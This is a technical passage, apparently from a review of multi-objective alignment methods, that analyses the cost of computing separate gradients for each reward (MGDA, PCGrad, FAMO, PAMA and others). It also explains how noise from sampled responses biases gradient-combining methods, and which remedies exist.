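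Lu and Jiang also look beyond one step and analyse when the combined score converges. They find that this depends partly on the model, for instance on how much probability it already gives to the best response. But they note that the combined score can converge while one of its parts declines, and that some of the quantities involved require too much computation for modern language models.

Comparing gradients would not have given a better warning. Lu and Jiang measured the cosine between per-objective gradients on three models, and on all three it was mostly non-negative and approached zero during training. PCGrad changes gradients only when their cosine is negative, so it would have done little in those runs.

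## What does a separate gradient for each objective cost?

A developer needs both objectives' gradients to measure the cosine between them. Ordinary training produces neither, because it adds the weighted rewards first and then computes one gradient, however many rewards there are. He and Maghsudi call MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad computationally infeasible for language models. Whether they are right depends on whether they mean the extra backward passes, the memory, the communication between devices, or the calculation of the weights.

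### The four costs

Training on a sampled response takes a forward pass, which computes the response's probability, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The usual estimate is two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. The objectives can share one forward pass because they all score the same text, but each needs its own backward pass. With five objectives, the update takes 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, or about 3.7 times as many.

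Each objective's gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it takes 14 GB of memory at two bytes per number or 28 GB at four. Storing gradients for five objectives takes 70 GB or 140 GB. Ordinary training of such a model with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB, for the weights, one gradient and the optimiser's running averages. Four more two-byte gradients add 56 GB.

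Separate gradients increase communication between devices, because large models train on many devices. Each device computes a gradient on its share of the batch, and the devices average their results. A method such as MGDA uses the inner products of these averaged gradients, which differ from the average of the devices' own inner products. The devices therefore generally have to exchange every objective's gradient, not just the combined one. With five objectives, they exchange about five times as much gradient data.

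The last cost is finding the weights from the inner products between gradients.

| Cost per update, 7 billion parameters | Weighted sum | Five separate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Backward passes | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient memory at two bytes per number | 14 GB | 70 GB |
| Gradient memory at four bytes per number | 28 GB | 140 GB |
| Gradients to average across devices | 1 | 5 |
| Multiplications for the inner products | 0 | about 10¹¹ |

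### Is the weight calculation the obstacle?

He and Maghsudi base much of their argument on the last row. For $n$ objectives and $d$ parameters, computing the inner products takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations. With 10 objectives and 10¹⁰ parameters, that is about 10¹² operations, compared with 10 for their own method. They call the difference an exponential improvement.

But 10¹² operations is a small number in this setting. One backward pass over a batch of 10⁵ tokens takes about

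$$4 \times 10^{10} \times 10^5 = 4 \times 10^{15}$$

operations, or 4,000 times as many, and ten objectives need ten such passes. The inner products therefore add about 0.0025% to the arithmetic. Once they are known, the problem that remains has ten unknowns.

Counting operations slightly understates the time needed for the inner products, because a processor spends most of that time fetching numbers from memory. Ten objectives have 55 distinct inner products (including each gradient with itself), and reading both gradients from memory for each one moves about 2.2 terabytes. A processor that reads 4 terabytes a second and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about half a second for the inner products and 100 seconds for the ten backward passes.

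He and Maghsudi's complexity analysis includes the inner products and the solver but omits the backward passes. It also includes storage, and the objection to storing separate gradients is sound, since ten gradients with 10 billion two-byte entries each take 200 GB. Their method also avoids the extra backward passes, which is a far larger saving than the one they claim.

### When generation takes most of the time

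Extra backward passes matter less when training spends most of its time on something else. In reinforcement learning, text generation often takes the most time, because the model generates tokens one at a time, whereas the update can process a whole response in parallel.

Let $b$ be the share of an ordinary training step that goes on the backward pass. With $m$ objectives, the step takes $1 + (m-1)b$ times as long. Suppose that generation and the update account for the whole step, and that the update's time divides between forward and backward passes in the ratio 2 to 4. The step then lengthens by these factors:

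| Share of time spent on generation | Two objectives | Five objectives | Ten objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| 80% | 1.13 | 1.53 | 2.20 |
| 90% | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.60 |

These are calculations rather than measurements, and generation's share of the time depends on choices such as how often training reuses each batch. He and Maghsudi made four passes over each batch. If generation takes 80% of the time with a single pass, it takes 50% with four.

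Using two objectives is practical in almost every case in the table. Using five takes considerably more compute but is still feasible, though a developer who can accept 53% more time per step could instead use that time to sample more responses, which also improves the gradient. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get the weights without computing full gradients.

### Cutting the network where the objectives separate

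Sener and Koltun's shortcut for multi-task networks is called MGDA-UB, for upper bound. Let $Z$ be the output of the shared layers. By the chain rule, each task's gradient with respect to the shared parameters is $J^\top \nabla_Z f_i$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $Z$ with respect to those parameters. Therefore

$$\Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla_\theta f_i \Big\|^2 \;\le\; \|J\|^2 \; \Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla_Z f_i \Big\|^2.$$

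The factor $\|J\|^2$ does not depend on the weights, so MGDA-UB minimises only the other factor. Each task then needs a backward pass only through its own short head, and one further pass propagates the combined gradient through the shared layers.

A language model has no task heads, so there is no point partway through the network where the objectives separate. They differ only in the advantages $a_i(k)$ that multiply each response's log-probability gradient $\phi_k$. The nearest equivalent of $Z$ is therefore the list of the sampled responses' log-probabilities, and the problem becomes

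$$\min_\lambda \; \sum_{k=1}^K \Big( \sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i(k) \Big)^2, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

This takes no backward pass to set up. With 10 objectives and 1,000 responses, it needs about 10⁵ multiplications. It discards the overlap between responses, given by the inner products $\langle \phi_k, \phi_l\rangle$, which determine how making one response more likely affects the others.

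That loss can be serious. He and Maghsudi restate Sener and Koltun's theorem for MGDA-UB, which assumes that $J$ has full rank. It concludes that the combined gradient either is zero at a Pareto stationary point or gives a step that improves every objective. The first part holds, but the second can fail. Take two responses with $\phi_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\phi_2 = (1, 1)$, so that $J$ has full rank. Let their advantages be 1 and 1 on the first objective, and 1 and −2 on the second. Leaving out the common factor $1/K$, the true gradients are

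$$g_1 = \phi_1 + \phi_2 = (2, 1), \qquad g_2 = \phi_1 - 2\phi_2 = (-1, -2).$$

The shortcut finds the shortest weighted average of (1, 1) and (1, −2), which is (1, 0), with weights 2/3 and 1/3. The resulting update is also (1, 0). Its inner product with $g_1$ is 2 and with $g_2$ is −1, so the second objective gets worse. MGDA on the full gradients uses equal weights and steps along (0.5, −0.5), which improves both objectives equally.

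### Keeping fewer numbers

Another approach is to compute gradients for only some of the parameters. Li and colleagues do this in GAPO, their version of MGDA that rescales each gradient by its length. Keeping $m$ full gradients for a model with $n$ parameters requires storing $mn$ numbers, so they use only the last layer's gradients. The model they trained, Mistral-7B, has an output matrix of about 131 million entries. If that is the last layer, five gradients take 1.3 GB instead of about 70 GB. A backward pass that only needs the last layer's gradients can also stop there, which can save most of the extra computation.

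Choosing weights from last-layer gradients assumes that objectives conflict in that layer in the same way as elsewhere. Suppose that the full gradients of two losses are (1, 3) and (1, −1), and that only the first coordinate belongs to the last layer. The last-layer gradients are then identical, so any weights seem equally good. Equal weights give (1, 1), whose inner products with the full gradients are 4 and 0. To first order, a step against (1, 1) therefore lowers the first loss but leaves the second unchanged. MGDA on the full gradients would choose weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and step against (1, 0), which lowers both losses equally. Li and colleagues prove that GAPO's direction improves every objective, but the proof uses full gradients and does not carry over to weights taken from one layer.

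Low-rank adapters instead shrink the gradient by reducing the number of trained parameters. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 64, the correction has about 524,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. In their largest experiment, He and Maghsudi trained LLaMA-2 7B with rank-64 adapters. Adapters on two attention matrices in each of the model's 32 layers would have 34 million parameters, and adapters on all seven large matrices in each layer would have 160 million. Ten gradients would therefore take between 0.7 and 3.2 GB, so memory was no obstacle to ordinary MGDA in that experiment.

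Adapters reduce the compute needed for each backward pass, but every objective still needs its own pass. About half the work in a backward pass is computing gradients for the weights, and frozen weights don't need any. The other half, which carries the error signal back through the layers, remains. Adapters also restrict training to models that differ from the original by a low-rank correction, and any Pareto stationary point is stationary only with respect to the adapters.

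Random projection takes every parameter in the network into account. MGDA needs only the inner products between gradients to find its weights, and randomly projecting the gradients to far fewer dimensions roughly preserves those inner products. For example, the developer can assign every parameter a random sign and one of 10,000 slots, then add up the signed gradient entries in each slot. For nearly perpendicular gradients, the error in the cosine is then typically about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The developer computes one objective's gradient, keeps the 10,000 sums, discards the gradient, and moves on to the next objective.

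Once the weights are known, one more backward pass on the weighted sum of the advantages gives the combined gradient, because weighting rewards and weighting gradients are equivalent. Projection therefore reduces the memory requirement to about one gradient but raises the number of backward passes from $m$ to $m+1$, which suits a developer who is short of memory but not time. The error of 0.01 can also reverse the sign of a very small cosine, and the cosines that Lu and Jiang measured approached zero during training.

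### Solving the problem one bucket at a time

Software for distributed training already divides parameters into buckets, so that devices can exchange one part of the gradient while holding little else. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs MGDA, CAGrad or PCGrad separately inside each bucket. Each objective is the supervised loss for one language, and each GPU processes text in a different language. As soon as the backward pass has filled a bucket, the GPUs take turns broadcasting their part of the gradient through a single reusable buffer, and each GPU computes inner products as the data arrive. The solver then chooses weights for that bucket, and the GPUs add up the weighted gradients before moving on to the next bucket.

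Hoang and colleagues measured peak memory per GPU with eight languages:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Buckets of 500 million entries | One bucket for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36.3 GB | 39.1 GB | 55.2 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5 GB | 61.3 GB | 85.9 GB |

The right-hand column already benefits from the reusable buffer. Storing all eight gradients on every GPU would take far more.

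Training time on Llama-3-8B rose modestly, from 0.6 hours on eight GPUs with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.7 with CAGrad and 0.8 with MGDA and PCGrad. The method doesn't reduce communication, because each GPU still receives the other seven languages' gradients at every step. For 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, that adds 112 GB to the normal traffic.

These timings do not show how much compute separate gradients would take in alignment. Each language has its own text, so training on eight languages across eight GPUs takes no more backward passes than ordinary training on the same batch. If eight rewards scored the same responses, each response would need eight backward passes. Supervised training also generates no text, so the timings do not show what share of alignment's training time would go to generation.

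Choosing weights separately for each bucket also weakens the guarantee. Hoang and colleagues prove that bucketed MGDA improves every objective at first order whenever it moves, but it can stop too early. Suppose two losses have gradients (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and each coordinate is its own bucket. Weights of 1/2 and 1/2 give zero in the first bucket, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give zero in the second, so the update is zero even though a small step along (−3, −2) would lower both losses. The point is not Pareto stationary, because no single pair of weights cancels both coordinates.

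The choice of buckets made little difference in practice. Hoang and colleagues tried buckets of 100 million to a billion entries, buckets that followed the layers, and one bucket for the whole model. Average scores for a given method, model and set of languages varied by at most 1.3 points, and using one bucket was not consistently better. They also found that conflict differs between layers and is often concentrated in the early or late ones, which is some evidence against relying on the last layer alone, at least when the objectives are languages.

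### Loss changes in place of gradients

FAMO (fast adaptive multitask optimisation), which Liu, Feng and colleagues published in 2023, avoids separate gradients altogether. It relies on a property of MGDA's problem. Let $d = \sum_j \lambda_j g_j$ be the combined vector. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda_i}\, \tfrac12 \Big\| \sum_j \lambda_j g_j \Big\|^2 = \langle g_i, d \rangle.$$

A step of size $\eta$ against $d$ lowers loss $i$ by about $\eta \langle g_i, d\rangle$. Dividing the observed fall in each loss by $\eta$ therefore estimates the derivative needed to improve the loss weights. FAMO takes a step with the current weights, measures the losses again, and moves weight from the losses that fell most to those that fell least. It uses the logarithms of the losses, so its target is equal relative improvement.

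In the first example of MGDA, a step against the plain average of the gradients lowered only the first loss, so this rule would move weight to the second. If the gradients stayed the same and the rule used the losses themselves, the weights would approach MGDA's 0.4 and 0.6 over many steps.

Each update takes one backward pass and one extra forward pass, regardless of the number of objectives. However, steps are no longer guaranteed to improve every objective, because the objective weights make only one small adjustment per step and always lag behind the gradients, which change as the model does.

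Applying this to rewards raises two difficulties. Rewards can be negative, in which case they have no logarithm, and the change in average reward after one step is usually small compared with the variation between samples. A developer can avoid drawing new samples by reusing the old ones. If $\Delta\theta$ is the step that training took, then

$$\langle \nabla J_i, \Delta\theta \rangle \approx \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K a_i(k)\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y_k \mid x_k) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid x_k)\big].$$

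The bracket is the same for every objective, so one forward pass after the step is enough to compute it. PPO already computes these log-probabilities when it reuses a batch. Unlike the shortcut based on advantages alone, this estimate includes the overlap between responses, because it uses the change in each response's probability caused by the step. But it still has the noise of the original sample, and it describes only the direction that training took.

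### PAMA

He and Maghsudi's own shortcut, PAMA (Pareto multi-objective alignment), computes the weights in closed form from advantages alone, and they claim that it converges to a Pareto stationary point. It uses Noon PPO (for "no negative"), a variant of PPO that replaces every negative advantage with zero. Training can therefore make good responses more likely, but it never directly makes bad ones less likely.

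For a response with advantages $A_i$ (zero where clipping applies) and a shared gradient direction $v$, He and Maghsudi apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to MGDA's problem:

$$\Big\| \sum_i \lambda_i A_i\, v \Big\|^2 \;\le\; \Big( \sum_i \lambda_i A_i \Big)^2 \|v\|^2.$$

They drop $\|v\|^2$, which does not depend on the weights, and minimise $\big(\sum_i \lambda_i A_i\big)^2$. The weighted average $\sum_i \lambda_i A_i$ can take any value between the smallest and largest advantages, so the best value is the one in that range nearest to zero. If the advantages are 0.5 and 2, that value is 0.5, and the first objective gets all the weight. If the advantages are −1 and 2, the value is 0, and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

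Noon PPO has no negative advantages, so the answer is always the smallest advantage. If training solves the problem for each response separately, as the pseudocode suggests, PAMA in effect multiplies each response's gradient by its lowest advantage on any objective, and ignores the response if any advantage is zero or negative. This rule has some appeal. In the locked door example, with all three responses equally likely, PAMA reinforces only the locksmith response, which scores well on both objectives.

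For a single response, the inequality is an equality, because a number times a vector has exactly that length. The equality can fail when there is more than one response, and MGDA's problem concerns the gradient of an expectation, which averages over many. He and Maghsudi leave out the expectation for simplicity. This affects the derivation, although they say it does not.

If one response has advantages of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another has 0 and 1, each response's lowest advantage is zero, so PAMA makes no update. The true gradients are $\tfrac12\phi_1$ for helpfulness and $\tfrac12\phi_2$ for safety. If $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ point the same way or are perpendicular, a step along $\phi_1 + \phi_2$ improves both objectives. The point is Pareto stationary only if the two vectors are exactly opposed or one of them is zero, so a zero in PAMA's surrogate does not imply Pareto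 stationarity.

The convergence proof has a second gap. It shows that each step lowers an objective's loss by at least

$$\frac{\eta}{g}\,(A_i - g)\,\|G\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the optimal weighted average of the advantages and $G$ is the update. The losses have a lower bound, so the sum of these decreases is finite. The proof then concludes that the sum of $\|G\|^2$ is finite as well and that the updates shrink to zero. But $g$ equals the smallest advantage, so for that objective the factor $A_i - g$ is zero, and the bound places no limit on $\|G\|$. Even if the updates did shrink to zero, the example with two responses shows that training could stop at a point where both objectives can still improve.

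Both problems can be avoided without an extra backward pass. The sum of squares over responses, which came from moving MGDA-UB's cut point to the log-probabilities, also uses only advantages. It gives the two responses the same pair of weights, 1/2 and 1/2, and reinforces both. When its minimum is zero, the same weights cancel the advantages of every response, so the sampled gradients average to zero. It can still choose a step that harms an objective, as the earlier example showed, but it does not falsely identify the two-response case as a stationary point.

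PAMA's rule also discards a growing share of the data as objectives are added. Suppose a response has a 50% chance of a positive advantage on each objective, independently of the others. PAMA then learns from 25% of responses when there are two objectives, 3% when there are five and 0.1% when there are ten. If the objectives tend to conflict, these shares are lower.

He and Maghsudi tested only pairs of objectives, one of which was always response length. With GPT-2 (125 million parameters), PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum on both positive sentiment (2.32 against 1.62) and length (1.42 against 1.23). With LLaMA-2 7B, it had the highest harmlessness score (0.44 against −0.13 for the weighted sum) but the lowest length score (3.1 against 5.4). PAMA therefore made a different trade-off between the two objectives on LLaMA-2, and this result comes from a single random seed.

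The baseline labelled MGDA-UB is not Sener and Koltun's method. It minimises the same weighted average of advantages as PAMA, but uses ordinary PPO, which keeps negative advantages. On LLaMA-2 it scored 9.1 for length and −0.28 for harmlessness. The gap between it and PAMA therefore mostly reflects PAMA's removal of negative advantages, not a better way of choosing weights.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) pointed out that PAMA had been tried only with Noon PPO and two objectives, so its value for reasoning tasks and other algorithms was unclear. Lu and Jiang later compared nine algorithms, including PAMA, on their three MATH-500 rewards and reported that PAMA failed to learn on both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. They were promoting a method of their own, and they trained with REINFORCE++, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, rather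 than Noon PPO, which may have contributed to the failure. But one would expect PAMA's rule to fail here, because the Qwen2.5 model started with an accuracy of 2%, and even fewer responses are correct, clear and shorter than average at once.

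## What does noise from sampled text do to gradient-combining methods?

MGDA guarantees that a small step improves every objective, but only if the gradients are exact. Reinforcement learning on text estimates gradients from a limited number of sampled responses. The resulting noise is a bigger problem for MGDA than for fixed weights, because MGDA also uses the noisy gradients to choose its weights. When the weights are fixed, errors that average to zero in each gradient also average to zero in the weighted sum.

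### Where the noise comes from

Suppose a policy complies with a request with probability 0.6. To sample a response, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the policy complies if the number is below 0.6. If the draw is 0.3, raising the probability to 0.601 changes neither the response nor the reward. The sampled reward therefore has a derivative of zero everywhere except where the response flips, where it has no derivative. This is true even though the reward model is a differentiable network, because a tiny change in the policy's parameters leaves the reward model's input unchanged.

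The policy gradient avoids this problem by differentiating the probabilities of responses instead. The price is variance, which is worst when rewards are sparse. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer, controlled by a single logit, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The true gradient is $p(1-p)$. The estimate from one response is $1-p$ if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so its variance is $p(1-p)^3$. Dividing by the squared gradient gives

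$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}} = \frac{p(1-p)^3}{p^2(1-p)^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

This ratio is 1 if the policy is right with probability $p = 0.5$, but 99 if $p = 0.01$. Training then needs 99 responses to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient. Subtracting the mean reward removes the noise at $p = 0.5$, but only lowers the ratio from 99 to 97 at $p = 0.01$.

Long responses add noise because the same reward is applied to every token. For example, a response might have $T$ tokens, each an independent choice between two equally likely options with its own logit, and a reward of +1 or −1 that depends only on the last token. The gradient estimate for the last logit is always ½, which is correct. For each of the other logits, the estimate is ½ or −½ at random, although the true gradient is zero. The ratio of noise to signal is therefore $T-1$, or 499 for a response of 500 tokens.

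In supervised learning, a batch is a sample from a fixed dataset, and a developer who wants the exact gradient can process the whole dataset. When a language model is trained on its own responses, this is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. The distribution of responses also changes with the parameters, so after an update the old responses come from the old policy. Weighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one corrects for this in principle, but if every token in a 500-token response becomes 1% more likely, the ratio is already 145. PPO and GRPO instead use clipped ratios for single tokens, which keeps the variance manageable but makes the estimate biased.

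A value model, as in PPO, is another way to reduce the noise. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) finds that an imperfect value model can also bias the gradient estimate, and that larger batches cannot remove this bias. The analysis applies most directly to small control tasks, though experiments with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters showed the same qualitative pattern.

### How noisy are language model gradients?

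The ratio of noise to signal for a single sample is known as the gradient noise scale. It can be measured without knowing the true gradient $G$, because the average squared length of an estimate from $B$ samples is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat G_B\|^2 = \|G\|^2 + \frac{S}{B},$$

where $S$ is the variance of a one-sample estimate, added up over all parameters. Two batch sizes give two equations. If the average squared length is 101 with one sample and 2.56 with 64, then $S$ is 100, $\|G\|^2$ is 1, and the noise scale is 100. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) applied this method to OLMo language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using batches of 1 and 64 and averaging over 4,096 batches.

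*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports how the length of the GRPO gradient changed with batch size. If noise dominates, the length should fall in proportion to the inverse square root of the batch size, a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The fitted slope between batch sizes of 64 and 1,024 was −0.468. If that slope is accurate, the true gradient made up about 1% of the squared length at a batch size of 64 and 17% at 1,024. This calculation is rough because the runs did not all pass through the same parameters, but it suggests that a method that compares gradients at ordinary batch sizes is comparing mostly noise.

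### Unbiased gradients, biased step

Suppose two objectives share a single parameter and both true gradients are 1. The first gradient is known exactly, and the second is estimated as 3 or −1 with equal probability, so both estimates are unbiased. MGDA uses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, which in one dimension is the number between them nearest to zero. It returns 1 when the estimate is 3 and 0 when it is −1, so its average step is 0.5 instead of 1. Fixed equal weights give 2 or 0, which averages to the correct value of 1.

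With noise of $\pm s$, for $s$ up to 1, MGDA returns 1 when the noise is positive and $1-s$ when it is negative, so the average step is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 (1-s) = 1 - \frac{s}{2}.$$

The shortfall is half the typical size of the noise. Noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the shortfall.

The bias arises because the weights depend on the noise. MGDA gives the second estimate no weight when it is 3 and a weight of ½ when it is −1, so only the low estimate contributes to the combined gradient. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, using the closed-form weight for two objectives, which is a non-linear function of the sampled gradients.

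Liu and Vicente demonstrated this bias in four dimensions. They generated 3,000 gradient vectors for each of two objectives, drew 10,000 batches at each batch size, and compared the average MGDA step with the step from the true gradients. The bias fell as the batches grew and vanished when a batch contained all 3,000 vectors. No batch can contain every response a policy could generate, so larger batches can reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

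Other non-linear ways of combining objectives have a related problem. Suppose a developer maximises the logarithm of the average reward, so that low rewards count for more. Unlike the gradient of a weighted sum, the gradient then includes a factor of one over the average reward. If the true average is 0.5 but batches estimate it as 0.25 or 0.75 equally often, that factor averages 2.67 instead of 2. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that controlling this bias with large batches substantially raises the number of samples needed, and gives an estimator that avoids the increase.

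### Noise counts as length

The bias only slows training in one dimension, but in a model with billions of parameters it can also make MGDA harm an objective. Noise in that many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given gradient, so it barely changes the inner products between the objectives' gradients, but it makes each gradient estimate longer. MGDA uses the shortest combination of these estimates and therefore moves weight away from noisy objectives.

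Let two rewards have true gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ of length 1 with an inner product of −0.5. By symmetry, exact MGDA weights them equally, and the combined vector has an inner product of 0.25 with each, so a step along it raises both rewards. Now add noise with a squared length of 9 to the second gradient, perpendicular to both. The estimate's squared length becomes 10, and the closed-form weight on the first objective becomes

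$$\lambda_1 = \frac{10 + 0.5}{1 + 10 + 1} = 0.875.$$

The inner product of the step with the true second gradient is now $0.875 \times (-0.5) + 0.125 \times 1 = -0.31$. The second reward falls, even though fixed equal weights would have raised both rewards on average. This fall can't be detected from the batch. Measured against the sampled gradients, the step appears to raise both rewards by 0.81, because the noise in the step has a large inner product with the noise in the estimate.

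If both objectives are equally noisy, the noise moves MGDA's weights closer to equal. For gradients of (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the exact weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Adding independent noise with a squared length of 50 to each gradient changes the weights to 0.49 and 0.51. The inner product of the average step with the second gradient then falls from 0.4 to 0.04, barely above the zero that a plain average gives. The developer has computed separate gradients but gets almost the same update as from adding the rewards.

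### Rewards on the same responses

The noise is seldom independent when every reward scores the same text, because an unusually good response in a batch may raise several rewards together. In the one-parameter example, if both estimates contain the same error of $\pm s$, they are always equal, so MGDA returns their common value and the bias disappears. If the errors are opposite, the step averages $1-s$ and the bias is twice what it is when only one estimate is noisy.

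The inner product between two sampled gradients shows where these shared errors enter. In the earlier notation, with $a_i(k)$ for the advantage of response $k$ on objective $i$ and $\phi_k$ for its log-probability gradient, it splits into two parts:

$$\langle \hat g_i, \hat g_j\rangle = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k \ne l} a_i(k)\,a_j(l)\,\langle \phi_k, \phi_l\rangle + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k} a_i(k)\,a_j(k)\,\|\phi_k\|^2.$$

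If the responses are independent and the advantages do not share a baseline, the first sum estimates the true inner product, apart from a factor of $1 - 1/K$. The second sum pairs each response with itself, so it depends on whether the two rewards score individual responses similarly. It can reverse the sign of the measured inner product. Suppose the true gradients have length 1 and an inner product of −0.5, the noise in each has a squared length of 9, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.5. The measured inner product is $-0.5 + 4.5 = 4$ and the measured cosine is 0.4, so PCGrad would treat the gradients as compatible and leave them unchanged.

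When the second sum dominates and the $\phi_k$ are about equally long, MGDA chooses the weights under which the combined reward varies least between the sampled responses. Under the covariance law, the combined score rises in proportion to its own variance, so these weights also minimise its progress.

### One silent objective can stop the update

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if every response in a group receives the same safety score, every safety advantage is zero. If this happens for all the prompts in a batch, the estimated safety gradient is zero, unless a KL penalty adds its own gradient. MGDA updates the model using the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. When the safety gradient is zero, MGDA puts all its weight on safety and makes no update, even if the batch contains a useful gradient for helpfulness.

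Suppose each response independently has a 99% chance of passing a safety check. The chance that all the responses pass is 92% for one group of eight, 8% for 32 such groups, and negligible for 128. The same figures apply to a mathematics reward that the policy earns 1% of the time, except that the tied responses are all wrong. In both cases the true gradient is not zero, and a larger sample would have shown this.

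Larger batches make an exact stall unlikely, but a milder version remains. If only one group in 32 varies in safety while every group varies in helpfulness, the safety gradient is much shorter. Assuming that the nonzero group gradients are equally long and perpendicular to each other, and that the safety and helpfulness gradients are also perpendicular, MGDA gives safety a weight of 97% and helpfulness 3%, although helpfulness has 32 times as many informative groups.

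Leaving out any objective whose gradient is exactly zero fixes the first problem but not the second. Other gradient-combining methods do not stall this way. PCGrad keeps the other gradient because a zero vector does not conflict with it, and CAGrad with $c$ below 1 restricts its update to a ball around the average gradient that excludes zero.

### Larger batches and the 2026 rate

The simplest remedy is to increase the batch size as optimisation proceeds. Liu and Vicente call MGDA with sampled gradients the stochastic multi-gradient method (SMG). Their convergence proof requires the average error in each gradient to shrink at least as fast as the step size. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so if the step size at iteration $k$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, the batch size must grow in proportion to $k$, or to $k^2$ if the step size is proportional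 to $1/k$. Under this requirement, they prove convergence rates of $1/\sqrt{k}$ for convex objectives and $1/k$ for strongly convex ones, much as for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

Several assumptions behind gradient-combining methods fit language models poorly. These include convex objectives, a noise distribution that does not depend on the parameters, and independent noise across objectives. Another is that a small change in the gradients causes only a small change in the weights on the objectives, which is false even in one dimension. MGDA puts all the weight on the first objective when the gradients are 1 and 1.001, and moves it all to the second when the second gradient drops to 0.999.

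But the combined vector hardly changes in that example. Its length goes from 1 to 0.999. This is true in general: an error in the gradients changes the length of the shortest weighted average by no more than the size of the error. In July 2026, Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, used this fact to prove a much faster rate for SMG without assuming convexity. Let $R(\theta)$ be the squared length of the exact MGDA vector, which is zero at a Pareto stationary point. With $m$ objectives, a constant and sufficiently small step size $\alpha$, and batches of size $B_t$, the bound is

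$$\frac1T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\,R(\theta_t) \;\le\; \frac{8\,\Delta_i}{\alpha T} + (4+2m)\,\sigma^2\, \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{1}{B_t},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how far loss $i$ starts above its lower bound and $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of a one-sample gradient. If the batch size grows linearly, the right-hand side falls as $1/T$, up to a logarithm. The previous bound for the same method fell as $T^{-1/4}$.

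The theorem concerns minibatches from a fixed dataset. Its proof uses only unbiased estimates, bounded variance and smooth objectives, so it should carry over to responses sampled afresh from the current policy, though not to batches that PPO reuses. Chen credits ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking Extended with the initial proof strategy, and she then checked and reorganised the argument.

The improvement is smaller than the rate suggests when measured in rollouts (sampled responses). If the batch size at each step equals the step number, 1,000 steps take about 500,000 rollouts and 10,000 steps take about 50 million. Fernando and colleagues object that policy-gradient training with ever-larger batches may be infeasible.

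The bound also holds for a fixed batch size $B$, where its last term becomes a floor of $(4+2m)\sigma^2/B$, or $8\sigma^2/B$ for two objectives. Since $R$ can never exceed the squared length of the shortest gradient, the bound is uninformative unless the batch size is more than eight times that gradient's noise scale. With a noise scale of 1,000, for example, the bound would guarantee nothing for a batch of 8,000 responses, though such bounds are often pessimistic.

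### Remedies with a constant batch size

MoCo (multi-objective gradient with correction), which Fernando and colleagues introduced, keeps a running average of each objective's gradient. At every step it moves the average $y_i$ a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the new estimate $\hat g_i$:

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i + \beta\,(\hat g_i - y_i).$$

It then makes one small adjustment to the weights, using the averages instead of the latest gradients. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy changes slowly, averaging cuts the variance by a factor of 19, the same reduction as using a batch 19 times as large, without additional rollouts. Averaging also prevents exact stalls, because a batch of tied rewards shrinks the tracked gradient by only 10%.

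In exchange, the averages lag behind the policy by about nine steps, and training has to store one average per objective. Fernando and colleagues prove that the squared measure $R$ falls only as $T^{-1/12}$ in general, but as $T^{-1/2}$ if the objective values are bounded and the estimates have little bias. Many rewards are bounded, so the first condition is often easy to meet.

Double sampling removes the bias from the weight calculation itself. In the example with estimates of 3 and −1, squaring one estimate gives 9 or 1, which averages 5, although the true squared gradient is 1. Multiplying two independent estimates gives 9, −3, −3 or 1, which averages exactly 1. MoDo, from Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, computes gradient matrices $\hat G_1$ and $\hat G_2$ on two independent samples, with one column per objective, and updates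 the weights by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \Pi\big(\lambda - \gamma\, \hat G_1^\top \hat G_2\, \lambda\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size and $\Pi$ moves the result back to non-negative weights that add up to one. MoDo uses both samples to update the model as well.

For a language model, double sampling does not require extra rollouts. A developer can split the batch in two and compute each half's gradients separately, which takes the same number of backward passes but requires storing twice as many gradients. The batch should be split by prompt, keeping each GRPO group whole, because responses in the same group share a mean reward and so their advantages are not independent.

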